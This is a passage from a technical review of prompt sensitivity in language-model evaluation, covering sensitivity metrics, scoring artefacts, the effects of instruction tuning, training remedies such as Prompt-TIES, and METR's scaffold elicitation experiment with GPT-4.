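Without ties, the average Spearman correlation equals (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), so with hundreds of templates it is nearly equal to *W*. For the invented models above, *W* is 0.19.

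On ten simple language tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark, *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, perhaps partly because those prompts included an example of the expected answer format. T0pp ranked first on one of the harder tasks under one instruction and ninth under another, but the researchers picked that pair because its rankings agreed least. The *W* values are better evidence of the usual effect, and they still show that one instruction was a poor basis for ranking models on the simpler tasks. But a swap between nearly equal models affects *W* as much as a swap between very different ones, so a low value doesn't always mean that a buyer would choose badly.

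Mizrahi and colleagues argue that no single measure suits every purpose. They propose the maximum over templates for a developer who can pick one instruction for one application, and the average for a company describing a new model. For a platform with many uses, they combine the two:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)].

The term in square brackets penalises a model whose best score is far above its average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for the highest maximum, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%, so their combined scores are about 0.32 and 0.30. In the invented table, though, B scores 0.72 and A scores 0.71, although A is steady and B is not, so the combined score can hide a difference that a buyer might want to know about.

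### When the average stays still and the answers change

Model A scored 70% under both Template 1 and Template 4. Suppose its individual answers were as follows:

| Result on 100 questions | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right under both templates | 55 |
| Right only under Template 1 | 15 |
| Right only under Template 4 | 15 |
| Wrong under both templates | 15 |

The spread between these two templates is zero, yet the model is sensitive to the template on 30 questions. It answers each of them correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other.

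PromptSensiScore, the measure from *ProSA* (2024), picks up such changes. For each question *j*, it takes every pair of templates and averages the difference in the score *Y*:

*S*ⱼ = Σ |*Y*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ) − *Y*ⱼ(*p*ₖ)| / C(*n*, 2), summed over pairs of templates,

where C(*n*, 2) is the number of pairs. PromptSensiScore is the average of *S*ⱼ over all questions. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *S*ⱼ is the share of template pairs that disagree about question *j*. Model A's two templates give a PromptSensiScore of 0.30. With more templates, right-or-wrong marks can't bring the score up to 1. The 12 templates in *ProSA* allow at most 0.55, when half of them succeed and half fail on every question.

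Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in real tests. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point across 12 templates. But when people marked its answers to 50 of the questions, they found that it got 14% of them right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a much harder science test, the figure was 48%.

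Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compares the spread of average scores with the average spread on single questions. The first can never exceed the second, and they are equal only if the same templates are best and worst for every question. Sadrieh therefore uses

1 − (spread of averages) / (average spread per question)

as the share of the variation that a fixed ranking of templates cannot explain. It averaged 54% across the tests, and exceeded 70% on some. Finding a better template for a whole test would therefore leave much of the variation on single questions in place. The measure would also count purely random changes in answers, so it doesn't prove that particular wordings suit particular questions.

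All these calculations count questions that a model always gets wrong as perfectly stable, which makes weak models look less sensitive to prompts than they are. To correct for this, Sadrieh also reports variation on just the questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template.

The variation ratio can be calculated without an answer key. It is the share of answers that differ from the most common one, so if seven of ten versions of a question lead to the same answer, the ratio is 0.3. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) altered parts of the questions themselves and found that models with high ratios tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.88 when the models sampled their answers at random and −0.55 when they always took the most likely token. The alterations could change a question's meaning, so some of the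 changes in the answers may have been appropriate.

### Changes in probability

Accuracy can't distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore measure changes in probability. Suppose *N* prompts *x*₁, …, *x*_N share one meaning and lead to responses *y*₁, …, *y*_N, where response *y*ⱼ has *L*ⱼ tokens. The index for this set is

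ψ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |log [P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|,

and the POSIX index for a dataset is the average of ψ over its questions. Each term compares how likely a response is under the prompt that produced it and under another prompt. Dividing by the length keeps long responses from dominating.

Suppose a model answers "B" to two versions of a question, with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Both terms are log(0.9/0.6), so ψ is 0.41 even though the answer didn't change. Now suppose the model answers "C" to the second version, with probability 0.6 for "C" and 0.4 for "B". For the first version, the probabilities are 0.1 for "C" and 0.9 for "B". The terms become log(0.6/0.1) and log(0.9/0.4), and ψ rises to 1.30.

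The index increases when the responses are more varied, more evenly divided, less alike in meaning or less stable in probability. Chatterjee and colleagues used it to compare kinds of prompt change, with 20 versions of each kind. For the base model Llama-2-7b on multiple-choice questions, new templates gave an index of 1.12, paraphrases 0.16 and spelling errors 0.08. On open requests such as writing tasks, paraphrases had the largest effect for most models. This is a reason to specify the kind of change when quoting a model's sensitivity.

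The computation needed for the index grows with the square of the number of prompts, and testers need probabilities that a closed model may not provide. The index also doesn't measure whether answers are right. Two good answers in different words can raise it, though a user might be equally happy with either.

A still more detailed measure tracks how combinations of words in the question support the answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, hide different sets of words, calculate how much each combination contributes to the right answer's score, and compare these contributions under two templates. Even when the output stayed the same, most of the important contributions in their case studies reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Such changes may help researchers find the causes of prompt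 sensitivity, but they don't affect a user who gets the same answer. The choice of measure can also affect conclusions about training. Qin and colleagues find that tuned models are less sensitive than base models, while Chatterjee and colleagues find that tuning does not necessarily reduce sensitivity.

### Why prompts with the same meaning lead to different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain these differences mathematically. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and *y* a possible next token. If the states are close, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

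log P(*y* | **h**₁) − log P(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ **g** · (**h**₁ − **h**₀),

where the gradient **g** measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in **h**₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

|log P(*y* | **h**₁) − log P(*y* | **h**₀)| ≤ ‖**g**‖ × ‖**h**₁ − **h**₀‖, approximately.

If either length on the right were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give *y* almost the same probability. Liu and Chu tested 11 small models with at most 4 billion weights each. In Llama3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between the hidden states grew from nearly 0 to about 70, and the bound also grew. In contrast, an image classifier they trained moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive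 because they move prompts with the same meaning apart.

The mathematics gives only an upper limit on the difference, and a high limit doesn't mean the difference will be large. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so they could be at most 2 apart. The distance of 70 for the language model shows that they did not scale its vectors the same way. Hidden states often get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance even if the two states pointed in similar directions. The Taylor approximation may also be poor at a distance of 70, as Liu and Chu partly acknowledge.

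They also tried to test the cause directly by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states. But it doesn't explain why the states diverged, because copying one state over the other should make the outputs more alike under almost any theory, especially in later layers.

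The bound has some predictive value. Within each model family, models with higher bounds tended to have higher PromptSensiScores. It is less clear that the distance between hidden states predicts which edits matter. Liu and Chu found that typing errors usually moved hidden states further than paraphrases did, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues found that paraphrases usually changed probabilities more than spelling errors did. However, Liu and Chu's paraphrases replaced at most three words, while Chatterjee and colleagues had whole questions rewritten.

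Liu and Chu also report that, in all but two models, the template explained more of the variation in the right answer's raw score than the question did. The template probably affects the models' answers less than this suggests. Some of the templates end with "Answer:" and others don't, which changes how likely any answer letter is to come next. If the scores of A, B, C and D all fall by the same amount, the same letter still scores highest.

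### Which measure to use

For a capability evaluation, the relevant score is the maximum across templates, since misuse takes only one working prompt. This maximum equals the capability C(*M*, *B*) when the budget *B* allows only the templates tested. If a score of 75 required safeguards, model B's mean of 70 would fall below the threshold even though two of its four templates score above it. Testers should report the best template's score on fresh questions, as with any template chosen for its score.

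The mean suits typical use if the templates resemble what people write. An average over 200 paraphrases written by GPT-3.5 weights them equally, but real customers may use a few wordings most of the time. A company with records of customers' requests could weight the templates to match. Models A and B have the same mean, so the company would also need the standard deviation to see that B's quality depends far more on the wording.

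The minimum is useful for judging reliability because it is the score a user would get with the worst wording tested. Sadrieh cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best. Such a score is strong evidence against relying on the model without controlling the prompt, but very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. When each answer matters individually, as in medical advice, the share of questions the model gets right under every template is more informative. Model A answers 55% of questions correctly under both of its templates, well below its 68% average on the worse template.

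The lowest score across templates keeps falling as testers add stranger wordings, so a low percentile, such as the score that 95% of templates exceed, is often more useful. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates such percentiles without asking every question in every template. It spreads a limited number of tests evenly over templates and questions, then uses a statistical model to estimate how each template would have scored on all the questions.

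## Are instruction-tuned models less sensitive to wording?

Instruction-tuned models' average scores across a whole test usually vary less with wording than base models' scores do. Some of the sensitivity reported in tuned models came from how researchers scored the answers. But a tuned model's answer to a single question still often changes with the phrasing, and training meant to reduce this has only partly worked.

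### Three findings that seem to conflict

*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared the base model LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. Each model answered MMLU's exam questions with three different wordings of the instruction. The base model's accuracy differed by 1.6 points between its best and worst wording, and the tuned models' by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The base model averaged only 31.1%, when guessing would give 25%, so the wording had little room to affect its score. The tuned models scored higher, from 33.6% to 45.3%, which left more room for variation, but their accuracy still varied less.

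Their test of factual statements gave a less clear result. The models completed the same fact in several forms, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The base model made matching predictions 81.9% of the time and the tuned models 80.5% to 84.8%. The base model's figure had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across contexts, and only six of the ten tuned models exceeded that figure by more than 1.4 points.

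Fierro and colleagues also gave the base model different prompts from the tuned models, choosing whatever seemed natural for each. This is fair to a base model, which would do badly with plain instructions, but the prompts may explain some of the difference. Not all comparisons favour tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard tuning made Llama-3-8B more sensitive than its base version on all three datasets they tried.

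Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, compared wordings that tuned models had seen in training with wordings they hadn't. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote most of the new instructions, wording them as they would for a real test. The researchers then tested the models on MMLU questions and a selection of BIG-bench tasks.

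| Model | Familiar instructions, % correct | New instructions, % correct | Change on MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion weights | 61.4 | 59.2 | −0.5 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | −0.6 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | +0.2 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | −0.9 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | −2.2 |

All five models did worse with the new instructions, though the drop for T0++ was not statistically significant. The losses on MMLU were small, which fits the small spreads that Fierro and colleagues found on the same test. The losses were larger on classification. On tasks with several categories, the smaller Alpaca model fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Among Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion weights, the gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as the models got larger.

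On seven BIG-bench datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. Both instructions required the same form of answer, so the model had probably learned to connect familiar wording with an answer format, and then worked out the task from the question. However, Sun and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results don't show whether tuning made the models more or less sensitive to the students' wordings, which might have been harder for any model.

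Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found the largest effect when they reworded the user's whole request in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each everyday request, then corrected the paraphrases by hand. An LLM judge estimated the chance that each answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-2-70B-chat's average score was 29.2% over all phrasings, but it scored 54.9% with the best phrasing and 9.4% with the worst.

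Cao and colleagues calculated that 45-point gap by picking the best and worst phrasing separately for each request and then averaging the results, so no single phrasing produced it. Suppose a model answers two requests, each phrased formally and casually. It scores 10 and 50 on the formal versions, and 40 and 20 on the casual ones. Both styles average 30, so there is no gap between them. But the best scores average 45 and the worst average 15, a gap of 30.

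The gap also grows with the number of phrasings, as any range does. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it averaged 16 points with two phrasings, 34 with five and 45 with all eleven, counting the original. The 16-point gap is a better guide to the effect of rewording a request once, but even that includes any inconsistency in the judge and any variation between answers to the same prompt.

The three results are therefore compatible. A tuned model can have a steadier average than its base model, do somewhat worse with unfamiliar instructions than with familiar ones, and still answer particular requests much better in one phrasing than in another.

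### How much of the sensitivity came from the scoring

All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Hua and colleagues tested newer models in September 2025 and argued that researchers had mistaken a problem with scoring for a problem with models. Their study covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had helped write.

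The usual way to score an open model on multiple-choice questions is log-likelihood scoring. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, a program looks up the probability that the model gives to each possible answer and takes the most likely one:

choice = the option *a* with the highest log P(*a* | *x*),

where *x* is the prompt. This works well if the answer would naturally come next. But one of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to "I" as its next word, 0.02 to "A" and 0.01 to "B". If allowed to write, it would go on to choose option B. The program compares only the letters and records A, perhaps because "A" is also a common way to start an English sentence.

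Hua and colleagues compared log-likelihood scoring with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Given the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, the judge decided whether the reply matched the answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

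Rankings became steadier too. The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates for five of the six tests.

| Test | Models | Fixed scoring rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
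| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | All 7 | None available | 0.81 |

ARC-Challenge is the most favourable case for their argument. On GPQA-Diamond the judge's rankings of the four open models still agreed only moderately. Adding the closed models raises the correlation to 0.90, but partly because any rank correlation rises when strong models are easy to tell from weak ones. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, the open models averaged 83% to 90% and the closed ones 94% to 96%, so changing the template would rarely move a model from one group to the other.

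On MATH, the fixed rule did as well as the judge. The rule extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, so it accepts a right answer in many forms. The scoring method only had to recognise right answers, which for some subjects doesn't require a second language model.

Hua and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of three undergraduates, who marked answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, giving 10,800 judgements. The answers came from Gemma-2 on the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini on the others. The students' majority verdict agreed with the judge's at 0.92 overall, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, where the students also agreed least with each other.

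Some sensitivity to wording remained under the same marking. For 73% of questions, the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all of them. This share was highest on SimpleQA, at 88%, and lowest on GPQA-Diamond, where Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 48% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter. That conclusion is reasonable for the average score on an easy test but hard to accept for GPQA-Diamond.

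They also tested two older tuned models. When the judge replaced rigid matching, Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Rigid matching had therefore exaggerated the sensitivity of at least some earlier models, and researchers who blamed the models were partly wrong. But the study includes no base models, so it can't show what tuning changed. It also varied only the template around each question. Cao and colleagues reworded the request itself and already used a judge, so rigid matching can't explain their result.

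### When the scoring problem reverses

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *When Punctuation Matters*. They changed the layout of prompts for 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and compared log-likelihood scoring with written answers, which had to match the correct answer exactly. Scores varied more with written answers in all eight models. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for log-likelihood scoring.

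Differences in which scoring method suited the prompts can reconcile the two studies. Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples in each prompt, in the same layout as the question. The examples showed that a bare answer came next, so the model's probabilities for the options were meaningful. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates had no examples and often asked for a whole sentence. Strict matching of written answers probably caused much of the variation in the first study, while scoring by option probabilities probably did so in the second. Neither method is safe for every prompt, and testers can find out which one is failing by reading some of the outputs.

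LLM judges may have a similar problem, because they are prompted language models too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judge prompts meant to be equivalent can lead to systematically different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this with 880 items, each under two wordings of the judge's instruction, and notes that a judge's verdict may also change when the identical prompt is repeated. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini, but they did not report trying other wordings of the judge's instruction. The close match with the students makes a serious error unlikely on most of their tests. Judges may be less consistent in studies like Cao and colleagues', because deciding which of two essays is better is harder than checking a short answer against a known one.

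### What remains in stronger models

Larger models were much less sensitive to prompt layout in Seleznyov and colleagues' tests. On ten of the tasks, the spread between the best and worst layouts averaged 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), compared with 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was only about 2 points more accurate than the Qwen model on these tasks (62.4% against 60.5%), so near-perfect accuracy does not explain its smaller spread.

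Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the large models' lower sensitivity to prompt layout to scale. But the large models also had different post-training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. On some individual tasks, layout still changed the score by 8 to 10 points, more than the averages suggest.

By late 2026 the leading models answered most simple questions correctly, which left less room for wording to matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November, uses 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy to test how reliably models do this. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts come in families of four, and for the strictest score, a model must be consistently right across a family.

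*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their family scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. When a family counted as solved after any success, all five scored 100%, so they could do every kind of task in the exam but didn't succeed every time.

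This is good evidence of unreliability and weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. The prompts in a family are related questions, since the variations can change the objects or the layout as well as the words. Random mistakes could also produce most of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors unrelated to the wording, will get four answers in a row right with probability

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885.

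That is already close to the observed average. Kelly and colleagues also report that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, so many failures probably came from misreading a picture. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the exam contains more of the models' weak spots than an ordinary set of easy questions would. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to keep the question and picture fixed, reword the request, and check whether the answers change more than they do when the same wording is rerun.

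### Good phrasings for one question and bad ones for another

Sadrieh tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights and found that, on average, 54% of the variation on single questions came from the interaction between phrasing and question. How well a template works therefore depends partly on the question, so developers can't solve the problem just by finding and dropping bad templates.

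The share varied a lot between tests. It was only about 15% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage. A few templates did badly on nearly every HellaSwag question, so dropping them would help. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the share was above 70% on average, and the best template for one question was often a poor choice for the next. The share fell from 66% in the smallest Qwen model to 41% in the largest, but only from 57% to 53% between the two Llama models.

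Since choosing better templates can't remove this kind of variation, Sadrieh looked for a cause in training. Models are often trained on several phrasings of each example to make them less sensitive to wording. For each weight, training calculates a gradient, which indicates the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. Different phrasings give different gradients, and training normally averages them.

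In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights. Sadrieh calls this interference and measures its cost as

cancellation = 1 − (length of the average gradient) / (average length of the gradients).

The result was 0.197, so averaging removed about a fifth of the gradient's size.

These figures sound worse than they are. With five phrasings and completely random directions, at least two would disagree on about 94% of weights, so 57% means that the phrasings agree much more than chance would predict. The loss of a fifth also follows from the gradients' overall similarity. If *k* gradients have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of *c*, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, then

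cancellation = 1 − √[(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*].

Sadrieh measured *c* at 0.54. With *k* = 5, close to the average number of templates in the training data, the formula gives 0.20. Some of that loss may be useful, because averaging weakens what is specific to one phrasing and keeps what the phrasings share.

Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, tries to prevent the cancellation. It works in three steps:

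1. For each phrasing, it sets the smallest 20% of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the values from all phrasings and keeps the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the values that have that sign.

Here is what happens to two weights under three phrasings, leaving out the first step:

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Ordinary average | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
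| First weight | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Second weight | 2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |

Prompt-TIES moves both weights in the same direction as ordinary training, but further, because the minority phrasing no longer reduces the change. A second version, Prompt-DARE, changes the first step: it sets a random 20% of the values to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate.

### What the training gained

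Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, so both the tasks and the templates were new to them. The main measure was how much a model's score on a single question varied across templates, counting only questions the model could answer with at least one template. On the two smallest models, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and a Llama model with 1 billion, the two methods roughly halved this variance compared with the alternatives. The Qwen model also became the most accurate, while the Llama model lost some accuracy.

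The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion weights, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. This method saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The gradients conflicted about as much in the large Llama model as in the small one, so Sadrieh suspects that merging gradients weight by weight doesn't suit LoRA. Model size mattered more than the training method. The best variance was about 0.06 for the small models and below 0.03 for the large ones.

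A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Sadrieh read the small Llama model's answers to six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect. The questions were chosen because an ordinarily trained version of the model had been especially unstable on them. The version trained with Prompt-TIES answered four of the six the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

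Scoring affects these results too. Sadrieh's main score measures how many words a written answer shares with the correct one. The gap between the best and worst templates shrank when a program ranked the possible answers by probability instead. Hua and colleagues would suspect that word overlap exaggerates sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh argues that probability ranking hides it, because people use the text a model writes and never see its probabilities. In the COPA answers, at least, the model always wrote one of the two options, so the template had changed its choice.

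A simpler approach was to mix all the phrasings of all the training examples at random. Of the three arrangements Sadrieh tried, this raised accuracy most on three of the four models, but its steadiness was only average. On the small models, adding more templates per dataset generally raised accuracy and reduced variance, though each addition helped less. Choosing a single good template was not a substitute, because the best template often differed between models.

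Two other methods, both more elaborate, did worse. One adds a penalty when a model's predicted answers differ between phrasings. It was the best method on the large Llama model but did badly on both Qwen models, and even on the Llama models it made predictions agree only for tasks like those in training. The other trains a model to give phrasings of the same question similar hidden states. In a follow-up on the two small models, Sadrieh applied this training at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The hidden states became much more alike, but the answers did not become more consistent.

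That result casts some doubt on Liu and Chu's explanation, described earlier, that models are sensitive to wording because they move prompts with the same meaning apart. If distance between hidden states were the main cause, bringing them together should have reduced sensitivity. But the evidence is mixed, since Sun and colleagues did reduce their models' sensitivity by training a few extra inputs to give equivalent instructions similar internal representations. Fierro and colleagues also found that tuning usually brought paraphrases closer together relative to unrelated sentences.

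### Training compared with cheaper remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on the same eight models, with 1 to 9 billion weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA on examples in varied layouts raised accuracy considerably but significantly reduced the spread on only one model. Adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions increased the spread and lowered accuracy compared with fine-tuning without it. Both findings agree fairly well with Sadrieh's, although the two studies varied different parts of the prompt. Together, the studies suggest that light training on many versions of a prompt mainly teaches the tasks and does much less to make answers consistent.

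A correction that needs no training did better. Batch calibration, like the calibration once used for GPT-3, removes a model's general preference for some answers. For a batch of *B* inputs, it chooses the answer *y* with the highest value of

log P(*y* | *x*) − (1/*B*) Σᵢ log P(*y* | *x*ᵢ).

The second term is the answer's average log probability across the batch. Subtracting it significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. The success of such a simple correction suggests that layouts often shift a model's preference among the answers without changing how well it can tell the questions apart.

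Batch calibration works poorly when most inputs belong to one category. If 90% of them really do, the average reflects that, and subtracting it removes useful information. In such a test, its performance fell more than any other method's. It also needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's probabilities, so it can't help someone who wants an essay from a closed model.

For closed models, Seleznyov and colleagues asked each question in several layouts and took the most common answer. This reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. However, each question costs several times as much to answer this way.

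Cao and colleagues tried a related method for written requests, which averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the phrasings of a request. With this method, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31.4%, slightly above its average of 29.2% and far above the 9.4% for its worst phrasings, but the 13-billion-weight version lost almost 7 points. When the models rewrote the requests themselves, the largest model's average fell to 15.7%. The models were also bad at identifying which phrasings worked better. Given the best and worst phrasings of a request, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

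Voting and averaging suit a company that wants dependable answers, but they are less suitable for finding out the most a model can do, because they also lose the gains from unusually good phrasings. With the best phrasing of each request, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 54.9%, more than 23 points above its averaged result. Part of that difference is luck, since Cao and colleagues picked the best phrasings after seeing the scores. But someone who can recognise a good answer can try several phrasings and keep the best result, and a steadier average is little help in predicting what that person could get.

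## Do examples, prompting techniques and scaffolds still raise scores?

Besides rephrasing a request, testers can get more from a model by adding solved examples, asking for written reasoning, or building a better scaffold. In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compared the value of such work with that of a developer's post-training.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

A developer, or someone who steals the weights, could improve a model after it has been evaluated, so METR wanted to know how large a safety margin an evaluation needs. It built agents on several versions of GPT-4 and gave them 195 moderately easy tasks, such as programming puzzles, server repairs and science questions that allowed web browsing. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and its score had levelled off by that limit.

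The simplest scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, one for running Bash commands and one for running Python code. METR first changed the model and then improved the scaffold:

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Simple, with a demonstration of agent behaviour in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Simple | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | METR's improved prompts and tools, plus a reward model | 38% (±6) |

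The improved scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. At every step, the model also proposed eight actions, and the agent took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain could be between about zero and 16 points. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent greatly once its model has been competently tuned, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

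The base model's 5% is the least certain of the three scores. METR spent only a day or two on that model's prompt and thought more work would probably raise the score and shrink the gap. An hour of prompt writing had closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but errors matter more in agent tasks than in single requests. If a base model writes a usable action 95% of the time and one unusable action ends the run, only about 13% of runs will reach the end of a 40-action task, however well the model understands it.

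The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the differences. METR included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group, which favours tasks that distinguish between agents of about that strength. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface and left many obvious techniques untried, so its 8-point gain may understate what a better-equipped team could have achieved.

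METR also ran the same model with two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold. In this experiment, a poor scaffold lowered scores more easily than an elaborate one raised them.

### Solved examples and models that reason

Solved examples seem to help reasoning models less than they helped GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, reports that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance. The paper advises users to describe the problem directly, specify the output format and leave out examples.

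In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step, with and without worked solutions in the prompt. The examples appeared to help on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but the scoring program took the last number in each output, while the prompt told models to put their answers in a box. When the researchers changed the program to read the box, most of the stronger models did as well or better without examples.

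The content of the examples also had little effect on these models' accuracy. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" hardly changed the accuracy of the largest Qwen2.5 model. Two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, still improved significantly with examples under the corrected scoring, so the worked solutions did more for them than fix the format.

Examples can also lower scores by imposing an unfamiliar style. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. The examples were either worked solutions from the dataset or correct solutions that the model being tested had written. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns show the best result with 1 to 16 examples.

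| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Dataset examples | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 77.7 |

Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, lost almost 10 points when prompted with the dataset's examples but none when its own solutions served as the examples, so the longer prompt did not cause the drop. Pushkin and colleagues argue that having to copy an unfamiliar style and format interfered with solving the problem.

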